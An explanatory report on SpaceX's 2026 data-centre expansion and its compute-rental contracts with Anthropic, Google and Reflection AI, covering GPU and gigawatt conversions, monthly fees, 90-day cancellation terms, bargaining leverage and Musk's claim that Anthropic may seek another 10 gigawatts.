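# SpaceX's data centre expansion and Anthropic's demand for computing power

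## The two companies, the units and the events of November 2026

In November 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that the AI company Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, on top of what it already rents. He also expected SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts online by the end of 2027. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported both figures on 23 November. Both come from the supplier and refer to future capacity, the first being a possible request from one customer and the second SpaceX's own building target. At the end of June 2026 SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts installed.

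### The two companies

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat application and that businesses build into their own software. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

SpaceX builds and launches rockets, sells satellite internet under the name Starlink, and owns the AI company xAI, which it bought on 2 February 2026. Musk had founded xAI three years earlier. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) called the purchase an unconventional deal between two private firms that Musk controlled. SpaceX paid mostly in stock. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The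 AI unit, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. It also runs Colossus and Colossus II, the two data centre complexes in the Memphis area where Anthropic rents computing power.

SpaceX went public in June 2026, also on the Nasdaq, and raised about $85.7 billion after costs. Its market value reached $2 trillion that month. By early August it had fallen by close to $500 billion, with investors uneasy about how much the company was spending and how slowly the money was coming back (Hinchliffe, 2026, *On SpaceX's first earnings call, Elon Musk argues his plans aren't 'sci-fi'*). Because both companies sell shares to the American public, they have to describe their important contracts in filings, and much of what outsiders know about this arrangement comes from those documents.

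SpaceX had to explain to prospective shareholders why it rents chips to the maker of a competing model. In its S-1, the registration document that a company files before a public offering, it described a "dual monetization strategy" in which the same data centres serve its own models and paying outsiders. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, a WIRED report, quotes the phrase and SpaceX's assurance that it has enough capacity for both. The arrangement was already running when SpaceX filed. In a passage of the S-1 that Willison (2026) reproduced, SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while Anthropic rented capacity across both complexes for $1.25 billion a month. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

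The rents are high enough to make this attractive. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) told analysts that new spending on compute (the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models) was paying for itself in less than a year. Bavto (2026) points out that nobody on the call defined the costs in that calculation. If they include only the GPUs, and not the land, cooling plant and power equipment, the claim is much weaker. Musk also told the analysts to expect Grok training to use maybe 10% of SpaceX's compute, with far more going to inference or outside customers.

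A less flattering explanation is that Grok does not earn enough to fill the data centres. Revenue figures partly support this. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and about $2.6 billion in the second, and most of the increase came from renting out Colossus. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, could point to a tripling in the use of Grok in July, after the release of version 4.5. But the rental business kept growing too. In the second quarter it brought in $1.6 billion of SpaceX's $7.8 billion of revenue, about a fifth. By late November, Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, put the share at more than half. Udinmwen also describes Musk warning that renting might prove more profitable than developing new AI, and telling engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

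Musk's opinion of the tenant has varied. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) contrasts the size of the contracts with Musk's public criticism of Claude. In July, however, Musk conceded that Anthropic was ahead, writing that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", two of Anthropic's models. Zimmermann's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported the remark and Musk's admission that he had been "clearly wrong".

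### Training, inference and GPUs

Anthropic and SpaceXAI both want graphics processing units (GPUs) for the same two jobs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, which involves doing many simple calculations at once. AI models require much the same kind of computation.

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, GPUs run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months. Large training runs need tens of thousands of GPUs wired closely together, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Inference is using the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and each time someone sends Claude a question, GPUs run it through the model and produce the answer one piece, or token, at a time. AI companies charge business customers by the token.

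A lab pays for training before it has a model to sell. Inference grows with the number of customers and brings in revenue, so a lab short of GPUs loses sales. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, simulates a current frontier model serving coding work on recent Nvidia hardware and estimates that one gigawatt could bring in over $100 billion of revenue a year. Renting that gigawatt for a year would cost about $12 billion at $3 per GPU per hour, and up to $50 billion at the premium SemiAnalysis sees for large capacity available soon. The revenue estimate is not based on Anthropic's accounts, and it assumes that customers will buy all the tokens at current prices. Even so, the gap between revenue and rent is wide enough to explain why a lab would pay a rival's asking price.

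### Why the unit is the gigawatt

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity is used. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. When a company refers to "a gigawatt of compute", it means one or more data centres built to draw that much power in total.

Builders size data centres in gigawatts because the electricity supply and cooling limit what a site can hold, whichever chips it uses. Chip counts also become less useful as chips improve. The Colossus complexes contain three kinds of Nvidia system, the older H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300, so a total that counts them equally isn't very informative. However, gigawatts measure only the electricity going in. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt of 2027 equipment should do considerably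 more than a gigawatt of 2024 equipment.

SpaceX uses the unit for two quantities. Nameplate capacity is the power that its installed computing equipment is rated to draw. It was 400 MW in mid-2025, 1 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 GW at the end of June. Power and cooling capacity is the electricity supply and cooling that are ready at a site, whether or not there are chips to use them. A finished hall with working transformers and chillers but no GPUs counts only towards power and cooling capacity.

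SpaceX wants more power capacity than its chips need. Musk said on the August call that GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so it is better to have spare power than idle chips. But power capacity and compute capacity are easily confused in conversation. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on that call how sure Musk was of having close to 10 GW of nameplate compute by the end of 2027. Musk answered mostly about power and cooling, saying that the target was 20 GW and that he expected about 15. Someone who saw the 10, 15 and 20 GW figures in separate headlines could mistakenly think that SpaceX kept changing its plan.

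Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power* describes how GPU power use rises when a job begins, fluctuates rapidly while it runs, and drops abruptly when it ends. A site with 1 GW of nameplate capacity can therefore draw well under 1 GW at any particular moment.

### From watts to chips

Gigawatts are easier to picture when converted into GPUs. The GB300 NVL72 is a convenient basis for the conversion because SpaceX already uses GB300 chips and Nvidia sells them in this standard cabinet, or rack. Each liquid-cooled rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to Nvidia. It typically draws 132 to 140 kilowatts (kW), according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a hardware seller's summary of the manufacturer's brochure.

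Dividing 140 kW by 72 gives 1.94 kW per GPU. SemiAnalysis lists the chip at 1.4 kW, and the ordinary processors, networking and other parts of the rack use the rest. The building also needs power for pumps and chillers, and loses some in transformers and wiring. This overhead varies with climate and design. At an assumed 15%, each GPU needs about 2.24 kW, so one gigawatt supports roughly 447,000 GPUs in some 6,200 racks, and ten gigawatts supports about 4.5 million GPUs.

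The answer moves with the assumptions, though not by much:

| Rack power | Overhead for cooling and losses | Power per GPU | GPUs in 1 GW | GPUs in 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 kW | 10% | 2.02 kW | 496,000 | 5.0 million |
| 140 kW | 15% | 2.24 kW | 447,000 | 4.5 million |
| 140 kW | 30% | 2.53 kW | 396,000 | 4.0 million |

Prices provide a way to check this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues equate $12 billion per gigawatt per year with $3 per GPU per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so one GPU costs $26,280 a year and $12 billion pays for about 457,000 GPUs, which is within a few per cent of the figure in the middle row.

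The result may not carry over exactly to SpaceX, for two reasons. First, if a gigawatt of nameplate capacity counts only the computing equipment and not the cooling, it covers a little over 500,000 GB300 GPUs. Second, SpaceX plans to build its next capacity around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer design. Power draw per GPU has tended to rise with Nvidia's recent generations, and if Rubin follows that pattern, each gigawatt will support fewer GPUs. The Decoder estimates that growing to about 10 GW could take more than two million Rubin GPUs, while the GB300 calculation gives about 3.6 million for the same 8 GW of growth. An estimate for 10 GW therefore shouldn't be much more precise than "several million GPUs". According to SpaceX's offering documents, the whole Colossus build-out, current and planned, comes to roughly 540,000 GPUs.

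One of these GPUs, including its share of the building's power use, draws a little over 2 kW, about as much as an electric kettle. Ten gigawatts would run five million 2 kW kettles at once, and a data centre is meant to run day and night. SpaceX's gas-fired plant at Southaven, just over the state line from Memphis, had grown to more than 1.2 GW by July. SpaceX would need about eight plants of that size to supply 10 GW.

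### Timeline, February to November 2026

- **2 February:** SpaceX acquires xAI, the maker of Grok.
- **Early May:** Anthropic agrees to rent more than 300 MW at the first Colossus site, and later in the month extends the deal to Colossus II, as Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* recounts.
- **20 May:** SpaceX publishes its S-1 and discloses the Anthropic agreements, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totals over three years.
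- **June:** SpaceX lists on the Nasdaq.
- **July:** SpaceX releases Grok 4.5, and Musk concedes that Anthropic has the better models.
- **4 August:** SpaceX reports its first results as a public company, with 1.4 GW of nameplate compute installed. By then it has also announced a deal to rent compute to Google.
- **November:** Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq.
- **20 November:** IBTimes UK reports from Anthropic's securities filings that its agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion.
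- **23 November:** News reports carry Musk's statement that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW, and the target of at least 13 GW online by the end of 2027.
- **29 November:** Analysts at the bank Nomura call SpaceX Nvidia's largest customer since mid-year and expect it to take 20% to 40% of Nvidia's NVL72 racks in 2027, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic要跑？* ("Is Anthropic about to leave?").

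## What the rental contracts commit each side to

News reports valued the Anthropic deal at nearly $45 billion in May 2026 and at up to $120.5 billion in November. Both totals assume that the contracts run into 2029, although either side can end them in 2027. Anthropic's unavoidable payments probably total between $25 billion and $32 billion, including what it has paid since May.

### From $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month

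*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that analyses company filings, dates the first agreements to 3 May. Anthropic announced them on 6 May without giving a price. According to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the deal covered all of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis complexes, with over 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW of capacity. In June, Anthropic added newer GB200 chips at Colossus II.

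The price became public on 20 May, when SpaceX filed its S-1. The fullest account of the original terms is in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both complexes, plus the associated processors, storage and networking. It would pay less in May and June, while SpaceX brought the capacity into service, but SpaceX did not state how much less. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data.

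The deal then grew quickly. At the end of September, Reuters found a ceiling of $84.5 billion in Anthropic's listing documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) ("Anthropic signs compute deal with SpaceX worth up to $84.5 billion, cancellable on 90 days' notice"). The ceiling had risen to $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, in a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors's *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The two companies had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December, after which Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month. It repeated these figures in the version of the statement it filed on 10 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) ("Musk responds on Anthropic possibly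 not renewing its SpaceX compute lease").

The October terms come from Anthropic, the buyer. SpaceX did not name Anthropic in any filing between its June prospectus and the end of October, and its quarterly reports describe the rental contracts only as a group. In August, SpaceX told investors that customers could generally end their contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". This is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't confirm the dates or the price.

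### The "180-day lease" and the filed terms

SpaceX and Musk described the original exit terms in three different ways within two weeks. In the S-1 of 20 May, as Willison reproduced it, either party could leave on 90 days' notice, with no initial lock-in period. On 28 May, Musk wrote on X that the deal was "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". On 1 June, SpaceX amended its prospectus to say that either side could give notice after an initial three months. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported the last two versions.

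Musk's post is consistent with the amended prospectus if his 180 days included the notice period. Three months from 3 May is 3 August, and 90 days after that is 1 November, about 180 days after signing. Taken literally, his post means that nobody could give notice until 30 October, so the earliest exit would be 28 January 2027. The difference is about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. The amended prospectus is the better evidence, because SpaceX is legally answerable for what it tells investors there and changed the wording only days after Musk's post.

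The text of the contract would settle the matter, but SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the contract. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing it. A company must normally file a contract if its business depends substantially on it. In its answer of 1 June, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, SpaceX said that it did not depend on this one. It argued that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that, because advanced AI capacity was scarce, it could easily find other customers or use the chips itself.

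By October the two companies had moved the exit date back. According to Musk, SpaceX had asked for the short term in May, so it presumably got something in return for accepting a longer one. That was probably more business, since the monthly fee at full delivery is now about two and a half times the original.

### When each side can leave

The non-cancelable periods Anthropic lists under the October terms end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. Once each period ends, either side can cancel that agreement on 90 days' written notice.

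Anthropic gave only the months in which the first periods end, so each exit date is a range. If a party gives notice as soon as the first period ends, it can leave the January agreement between 1 April and 1 May, and the March agreement between 30 May and 29 June. Either company can leave one agreement without leaving the other, so Anthropic could drop part of the capacity in the spring and keep the rest.

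SpaceX has sold capacity to two other AI developers on similar terms. Google agreed on 5 June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) put the total at about $30 billion. Google paid a reduced fee before October, as Anthropic did in its first two months, but it also obtained a delivery deadline. If SpaceX had not supplied the chips by 30 September, Google could have ended the contract after a one-month grace period, or taken fewer chips and paid proportionally less. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

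The third customer is Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, which others can download and run. It agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029 for GB300 chips at Colossus II. Quartz (2026) puts the total at roughly $6.3 billion. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that, after the first three months, either party can give 90 days' notice to end the contract. It also noted that Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection, which was now renting Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought.

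| Contract | Monthly fee | Runs to | Either side can give notice from | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first agreement | About $3.1 billion for the two together | 2029 | January 2027 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 |
| Anthropic, second agreement | (included above) | 2029 | March 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | December 2029 | 1 October 2026 | 30 December 2026 |

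Google is firmly committed to six months at the full rate, from October to March, or about $5.5 billion out of $30 billion. Reflection was firmly committed to about $900 million out of $6.3 billion, but its initial period is already over. If neither side has given notice, Reflection's commitment is always just the next 90 days, or about $450 million.

In late November, Musk said that Google, too, wanted more capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) contrasts that remark with Google's right to leave its contract in 2027. A request for more capacity would not by itself extend the contract.

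### How much of the Anthropic money is firm

Anthropic's firm commitment can only be estimated, because the fee has been rising and the split of the full $3.1 billion monthly fee between the two agreements isn't known. This estimate assumes that the full fee starts on 1 December, that neither side can give notice during a non-cancelable period, and that the first agreement is the original one at $1.25 billion a month, which leaves $1.85 billion a month for the second. Anthropic would then owe four or five months of the first fee and six or seven of the second, for a total of between $16.1 billion and $19.2 billion.

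If the fees are reversed, the range is $14.9 billion to $18.0 billion. The most extreme splits, with nearly all the money in one agreement or the other, give $12.4 billion and $21.7 billion, so the answer doesn't depend very heavily on the split. Late delivery in December would lower it slightly.

Anthropic has also been paying since May, and SpaceX's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much. They list a large customer as Customer B, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Customer B supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion, and 34.5% in the third, or about $5.0 billion. The third-quarter figure works out at $1.68 billion a month, which is between the original fee and the full one and is consistent with capacity still arriving. Anthropic probably paid between that amount and the full $3.1 billion for each of October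 and November, which would bring its total payments up to the end of November to between $10 billion and $13 billion.

The two parts add up to the $25 billion to $32 billion mentioned above, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the $120.5 billion ceiling. The total would be smaller if the contract lets a party give notice during the non-cancelable period, to take effect on the day that period ends. That would remove up to three months' rent, which is $9.3 billion at the full rate. Anthropic's wording fits the higher estimate better, because it places the right to cancel on notice after the initial periods.

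These sums are much larger than those the original terms guaranteed. In June Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's firm commitment at no more than $3.8 billion, using the S-1 wording with no opening period. The three months that SpaceX added to the prospectus would have raised that to up to about $7.5 billion. SpaceX gained a good deal of security between June and October, even though the 90-day clause did not change.

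### What the $120.5 billion ceiling contains

The monthly fee of $3.1 billion accounts for most of the ceiling. Thirty payments from December 2026 to May 2029, when the original agreement was due to end, come to $93 billion, or 77% of the ceiling. Adding the estimated $10 billion to $13 billion for the months before December brings the total to between $103 billion and $106 billion.

That leaves about $15 billion to $18 billion. One possible explanation is that the companies extended the contracts beyond May 2029. At $3.1 billion a month, the remainder would last five or six months, until October or November. This is quite possible, since Anthropic says the terms run "into 2029". The other is that the ceiling includes room for spending that the fixed fee does not cover. Cape Fear Advisors considers both explanations. It assumes a wider range of fees for the early months, so it estimates that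 payments would reach the ceiling between late July and early December 2029.

IBTimes UK correctly described the $120.5 billion as a ceiling on what Anthropic has agreed to spend, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions. A headline that gives this figure as the price of the deal includes thirty or more months of optional rent that Anthropic has not promised to pay.

### What a GPU costs per hour

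Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs comes to $5.27 per GPU per hour, based on an average month of 730 hours. Google's fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs comes to $11.46, more than twice as much.

The $1.25 billion fee covers Anthropic's GPUs at both Colossus 1 and Colossus II, which SpaceX puts at 325,000. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* gives the fee alongside 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW, but 220,000 is the count for Colossus 1 alone, from the announcement of 6 May. Dividing the fee by that count would overstate the price, at $7.78 per GPU per hour. The difference between the two counts means that about 105,000 of Anthropic's GPUs must be at Colossus II.

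The age of the chips explains part of the price gap. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1. The H100 and H200 are older designs that do less work per hour, so a customer should pay less for them. If Anthropic paid Google's price for its 105,000 chips at Colossus II, the other 220,000 would cost it only $2.31 an hour each, a little below the $3 that SemiAnalysis uses as the ordinary rate for recent chips. A mix of old and new chips could account for the whole difference, but only if the older ones were fairly cheap.

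Electrical power gives a second way to compare the prices. Colossus 1 has 300 MW for 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kW each, while a GB300 needs about 2.2 kW, including its share of the rack and cooling. If Google gets GB300s and Anthropic's chips at Colossus II draw about the same power, Anthropic's original capacity is roughly 535 MW and Google's is roughly 246 MW. On those figures, Anthropic pays about $28 billion a year per gigawatt and Google about $45 billion. Google's price is still about 60% higher, so newer chips probably don't explain the whole difference.

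Timing and bargaining position may explain the rest. In the S-1, SpaceX presented the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" (the word "unused" no longer appeared in the June amendment). A supplier with idle capacity and a single customer willing to take all of it will usually accept a lower price. Google signed a month later, when SpaceX already had a large customer. Google also received a delivery guarantee, and probably chips that SpaceX had yet to install. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors infers from the start date that the chips were not yet installed, reasoning that a seller with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full rate immediately.

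Google may also have valued the capacity differently. TechCentral.ie's *Google pays SpaceX $920m dollars per month for AI computing power* (2026) describes the capacity as a way to absorb unexpected spikes in demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. Because Google has large data centres of its own, it could accept a high price for the small part of its supply that it needs at short notice. SpaceX has not published a breakdown of either fee, so we can only estimate how much each explanation matters, but the hardware seems likely to be the largest factor.

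The number of GPUs that the new $3.1 billion pays for depends on the price of the capacity Anthropic added after June. The extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 481,000 more GPUs at Anthropic's original average rate, or about 221,000 at Google's rate. Running 481,000 more GPUs would require over 1 GW of new capacity. SpaceX had 1.4 GW installed in June, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Musk expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic would therefore take between two-thirds and nearly all of the growth, and SpaceX would still have to supply a quarter of a gigawatt to Google.

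The higher price therefore looks more likely for the additions, and Anthropic's own comments also suggest it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's November amendment, in which Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter that "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but the amount is almost exactly what Customer B brought SpaceX that quarter. Reflection's contract doesn't help narrow the price, because its $150 million a month would rent about 39,000 GPUs at $5.27 an hour or 18,000 at $11.46.

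### Could SpaceX cancel and charge two or three times as much?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the All-In podcast on 8 November that the 90-day clause favours SpaceX. He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow data centre construction. If capacity became scarce, he said, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家 reported his argument in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) ("Musk responds on the SpaceX–Anthropic compute agreement").

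Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's income would fall if compute became abundant and cheap. He compared the arrangement to a casino and said neither side should complain about winning or losing.

Palihapitiya is right about the legal position. From January, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end the first agreement for any reason, which is too short for Anthropic to build a replacement. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100 MW data centre online on an undeveloped site. SpaceX's own fastest cluster at Colossus II took 91 days. Anthropic would have to find existing capacity in a market assumed to be short of it.

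The price is harder to defend. Doubling Anthropic's original rate of $5.27 an hour gives $10.54, which is less than Google already pays. A doubling is therefore not far-fetched for the first 325,000 chips, although many of them are older than what Google probably gets. But the relevant rate is now the average under the enlarged deal, which is between $5.27 and $7.78 on the two estimates of the chip count above. Three times that is $16 to $23 an hour, while the highest rent SemiAnalysis gives for large capacity available soon is equivalent to about $12.50.

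Anthropic's income also limits how far the rent could rise. Doubling the present fee would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. That revenue was up 47% on the previous quarter, so a doubled fee would take a smaller share of it by the spring. On SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate, each GPU would still earn more than a doubled rent if customers kept buying all its output at today's prices. A supplier that asked for two or three times the rent would risk its largest customer being unable to cover it if sales or prices fell.

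SpaceX's threat would also be convincing only if it had another buyer. It told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the capacity, but it was arguing at the time that it did not depend on Anthropic, and this claim supported that argument. The contract was also less than half its present size, and a buyer willing to pay $6 billion a month would be harder to find than one willing to pay $1.25 billion. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok instead, but it would then give up the rent.

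Anthropic's alternatives to renting from SpaceX improve with time. It expects its first gigawatt of AMD chips in the first half of 2027, and about 400 MW from the data centre company TeraWulf late that year. It has told investors it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives, and a November news report suggested that it would not keep the SpaceX capacity beyond mid-2027. SpaceX therefore probably has the most leverage in the first half of 2027, when it can give notice and much of the replacement capacity is still under construction. By 2028, Anthropic may instead use the notice clause to ask for a discount.

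Musk is right that a three-year contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice works much like one whose price follows the market with a three-month delay. SpaceX can ask for more if rents rise, and Anthropic can ask to pay less if they fall. However, an abrupt ending would hurt Anthropic more. SpaceX would lose income but keep the chips, while Anthropic would lose computing power it needs to serve some of its customers, who could then go to a competitor, possibly SpaceX itself.

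### The power to withdraw

Musk said in his posts of 28 May that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* treated this as a warning to Anthropic. SpaceX put the point more mildly in its prospectus, writing that the deal's structure would let it reallocate capacity to its own projects if needed.

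As both companies describe the termination clause, it does not require a reason once the initial periods are over. SpaceX could give notice because it wanted the chips for Grok, because another customer had offered more, or because Musk had decided that Anthropic was doing something terrible for the world. SpaceX would not have to allege a breach, so Anthropic would have none to dispute. This is an unusual amount of discretion for one AI developer to have over another, and it belongs largely to Musk, who was due to hold about 82% of the votes at SpaceX after its listing.

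In practice, the power would affect Claude's availability. Anthropic said in May that it would use the capacity mainly for inference for Claude subscribers. If it lost the capacity and could not replace it, customers would probably face tighter usage limits, slower responses or higher prices. Anthropic would keep its models, because it owns them under the contract. Training might also suffer if Anthropic moved chips from research to serving customers to fill the gap.

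If Customer B is Anthropic, its payments to SpaceX in the third quarter equalled about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's actual computing was probably smaller, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity than for the rest.

SpaceX could have some influence over Anthropic without ever giving notice, because a company whose supplier can leave in 90 days may hesitate to criticise that supplier, compete too aggressively for its customers or support regulation that would hurt it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has changed its behaviour in this way, and such restraint would be hard to detect from outside. Anthropic has a formal safeguard for its own decisions. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust with no financial stake in the company generally has the authority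 to elect a majority of its directors. But the trust has no say over whether SpaceX gives notice.

The 90-day clause is a poor outside check on Anthropic, even for people who distrust the company's own judgement. A regulator that wanted to restrict Anthropic would normally have to give reasons and defend them in court, whereas SpaceX sells a competing model, would gain from Anthropic's difficulties and need not explain itself to anyone. Withdrawing the capacity also might not stop the conduct that Musk objected to. Anthropic could continue on other suppliers' chips, and the capacity at Memphis would go to another AI developer or to Grok.

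## Anthropic's demand and the 10-gigawatt figure

From January 2027, Anthropic can give notice to end the first of its agreements with SpaceX. Two conflicting accounts of its plans appeared a week apart in November: posts on X said it would stop renting from SpaceX by the middle of 2027, and Musk said it would probably want another 10 GW. Anthropic has confirmed neither. The 10 GW figure probably comes from Anthropic's planning for what it would need if its sales kept growing very fast, rather than from an order.

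### The notes and Musk's answer

The first account appeared on 11 November, in posts that claimed to pass on notes from a meeting between Anthropic and stock analysts from banks and brokers. According to the notes, Anthropic would not continue the SpaceX contract past mid-2027. The person who posted them had not attended the meeting. Musk replied on X, and 凤凰网科技 reported the next day that he had said SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back, but that he thought the opposite would happen.

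Musk went much further on 18 November at the DealBook Summit, a conference run by the New York Times, where he said an "incremental 10 gigawatts" was Anthropic's "highest probability outcome". *Musk: Anthropic želi još 10 GW compute-a od SpaceX-a* (2026) ("Musk: Anthropic wants another 10 GW of compute from SpaceX"), from the Serbian technology site Štreberi, reports that he also spoke about it at the TomorrowX Summit. Štreberi and TMTPost both understood Musk to be passing on Anthropic's own view of what was most likely. TMTPost's account of the remark includes no start date, price or contract length.

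Anthropic's filings do not directly support either account. Another 10 GW would not fit under the $120.5 billion ceiling on its SpaceX spending, since it would cost about $120 billion a year even at ordinary rents. Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity, which is close to what was in the notes, but it gives no date and does not name SpaceX.

Anthropic also had a legal reason to say little. US securities rules limit what a company may say outside its prospectus while it is selling shares to the public, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day after Musk spoke. On 30 November, TMTPost still described the notes as unconfirmed, and Anthropic is not known to have accepted or rejected the 10 GW figure since then.

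The lack of an announcement from SpaceX does not rule out talks on a much larger deal, since such talks could be under way without any sign of them in its filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten current reports, the filings that companies use for important news, between SpaceX's June prospectus and the end of October. Only one announced a material agreement, which was a merger. Anthropic's monthly fee more than doubled over the same period without SpaceX reporting the increase under Anthropic's name.

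### A request, a forecast or a sales pitch

Anthropic repeatedly enlarged its deal with SpaceX between May and October, which gives some support to the idea that it has asked for more capacity. Musk also had some reason to be careful, because SpaceX is a listed company and shareholders can sue over false statements about its largest customer.

The difficulty with the 10 GW figure is its size. Going by the chip counts estimated earlier, Anthropic will be renting between 1 GW and 1.6 GW from SpaceX once the December deliveries are complete. Another 10 GW would be six to ten times that amount.

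Under its plans, SpaceX would not have 10 GW to rent to Anthropic by the end of 2027. TMTPost reports that on SpaceX's October earnings call, Musk expected the company to use about half of its compute internally and rent out the rest, with the split varying between 40/60 and 60/40. Of 13 GW, that would leave about 6.5 GW to rent out, or 7.8 GW at most, which also has to cover Google, Reflection and Anthropic's existing capacity. Supplying another 10 GW would take until 2028 or later, unless SpaceX built much faster than it expects or gave up most of the capacity it wants for itself.

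The phrase "highest probability outcome" suggests a forecast, with odds assigned to several outcomes, rather than an order with a set amount and date. Anthropic does plan this way, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at the previous DealBook Summit, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises his remarks. Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and may not have the revenue to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects growth to be better about nine times in ten.

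If a company signs firm contracts only for the computing power it would need in its 10th-percentile demand forecast, it will need considerably more in its most likely case. Anthropic could have shown SpaceX a central forecast that exceeded its contracted supply by 10 GW and asked how much of that gap SpaceX could fill, without promising to buy anything.

Musk had several reasons to make such a figure public. TMTPost points out that, at an even split, SpaceX would need tenants for 6.5 GW by the end of 2027, more than twice the total capacity it expects to have at the end of 2026. Its two largest tenants can both give notice early in the new year. SpaceX was also borrowing heavily, and on 20 November, two days after the summit, it increased a chip financing from about $40 billion to $44 billion. Lenders presumably like to hear that the main tenant wants to expand. According to IT之家, SpaceX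 has forecast revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once 10 GW is running, and it can't earn that much without very large customers.

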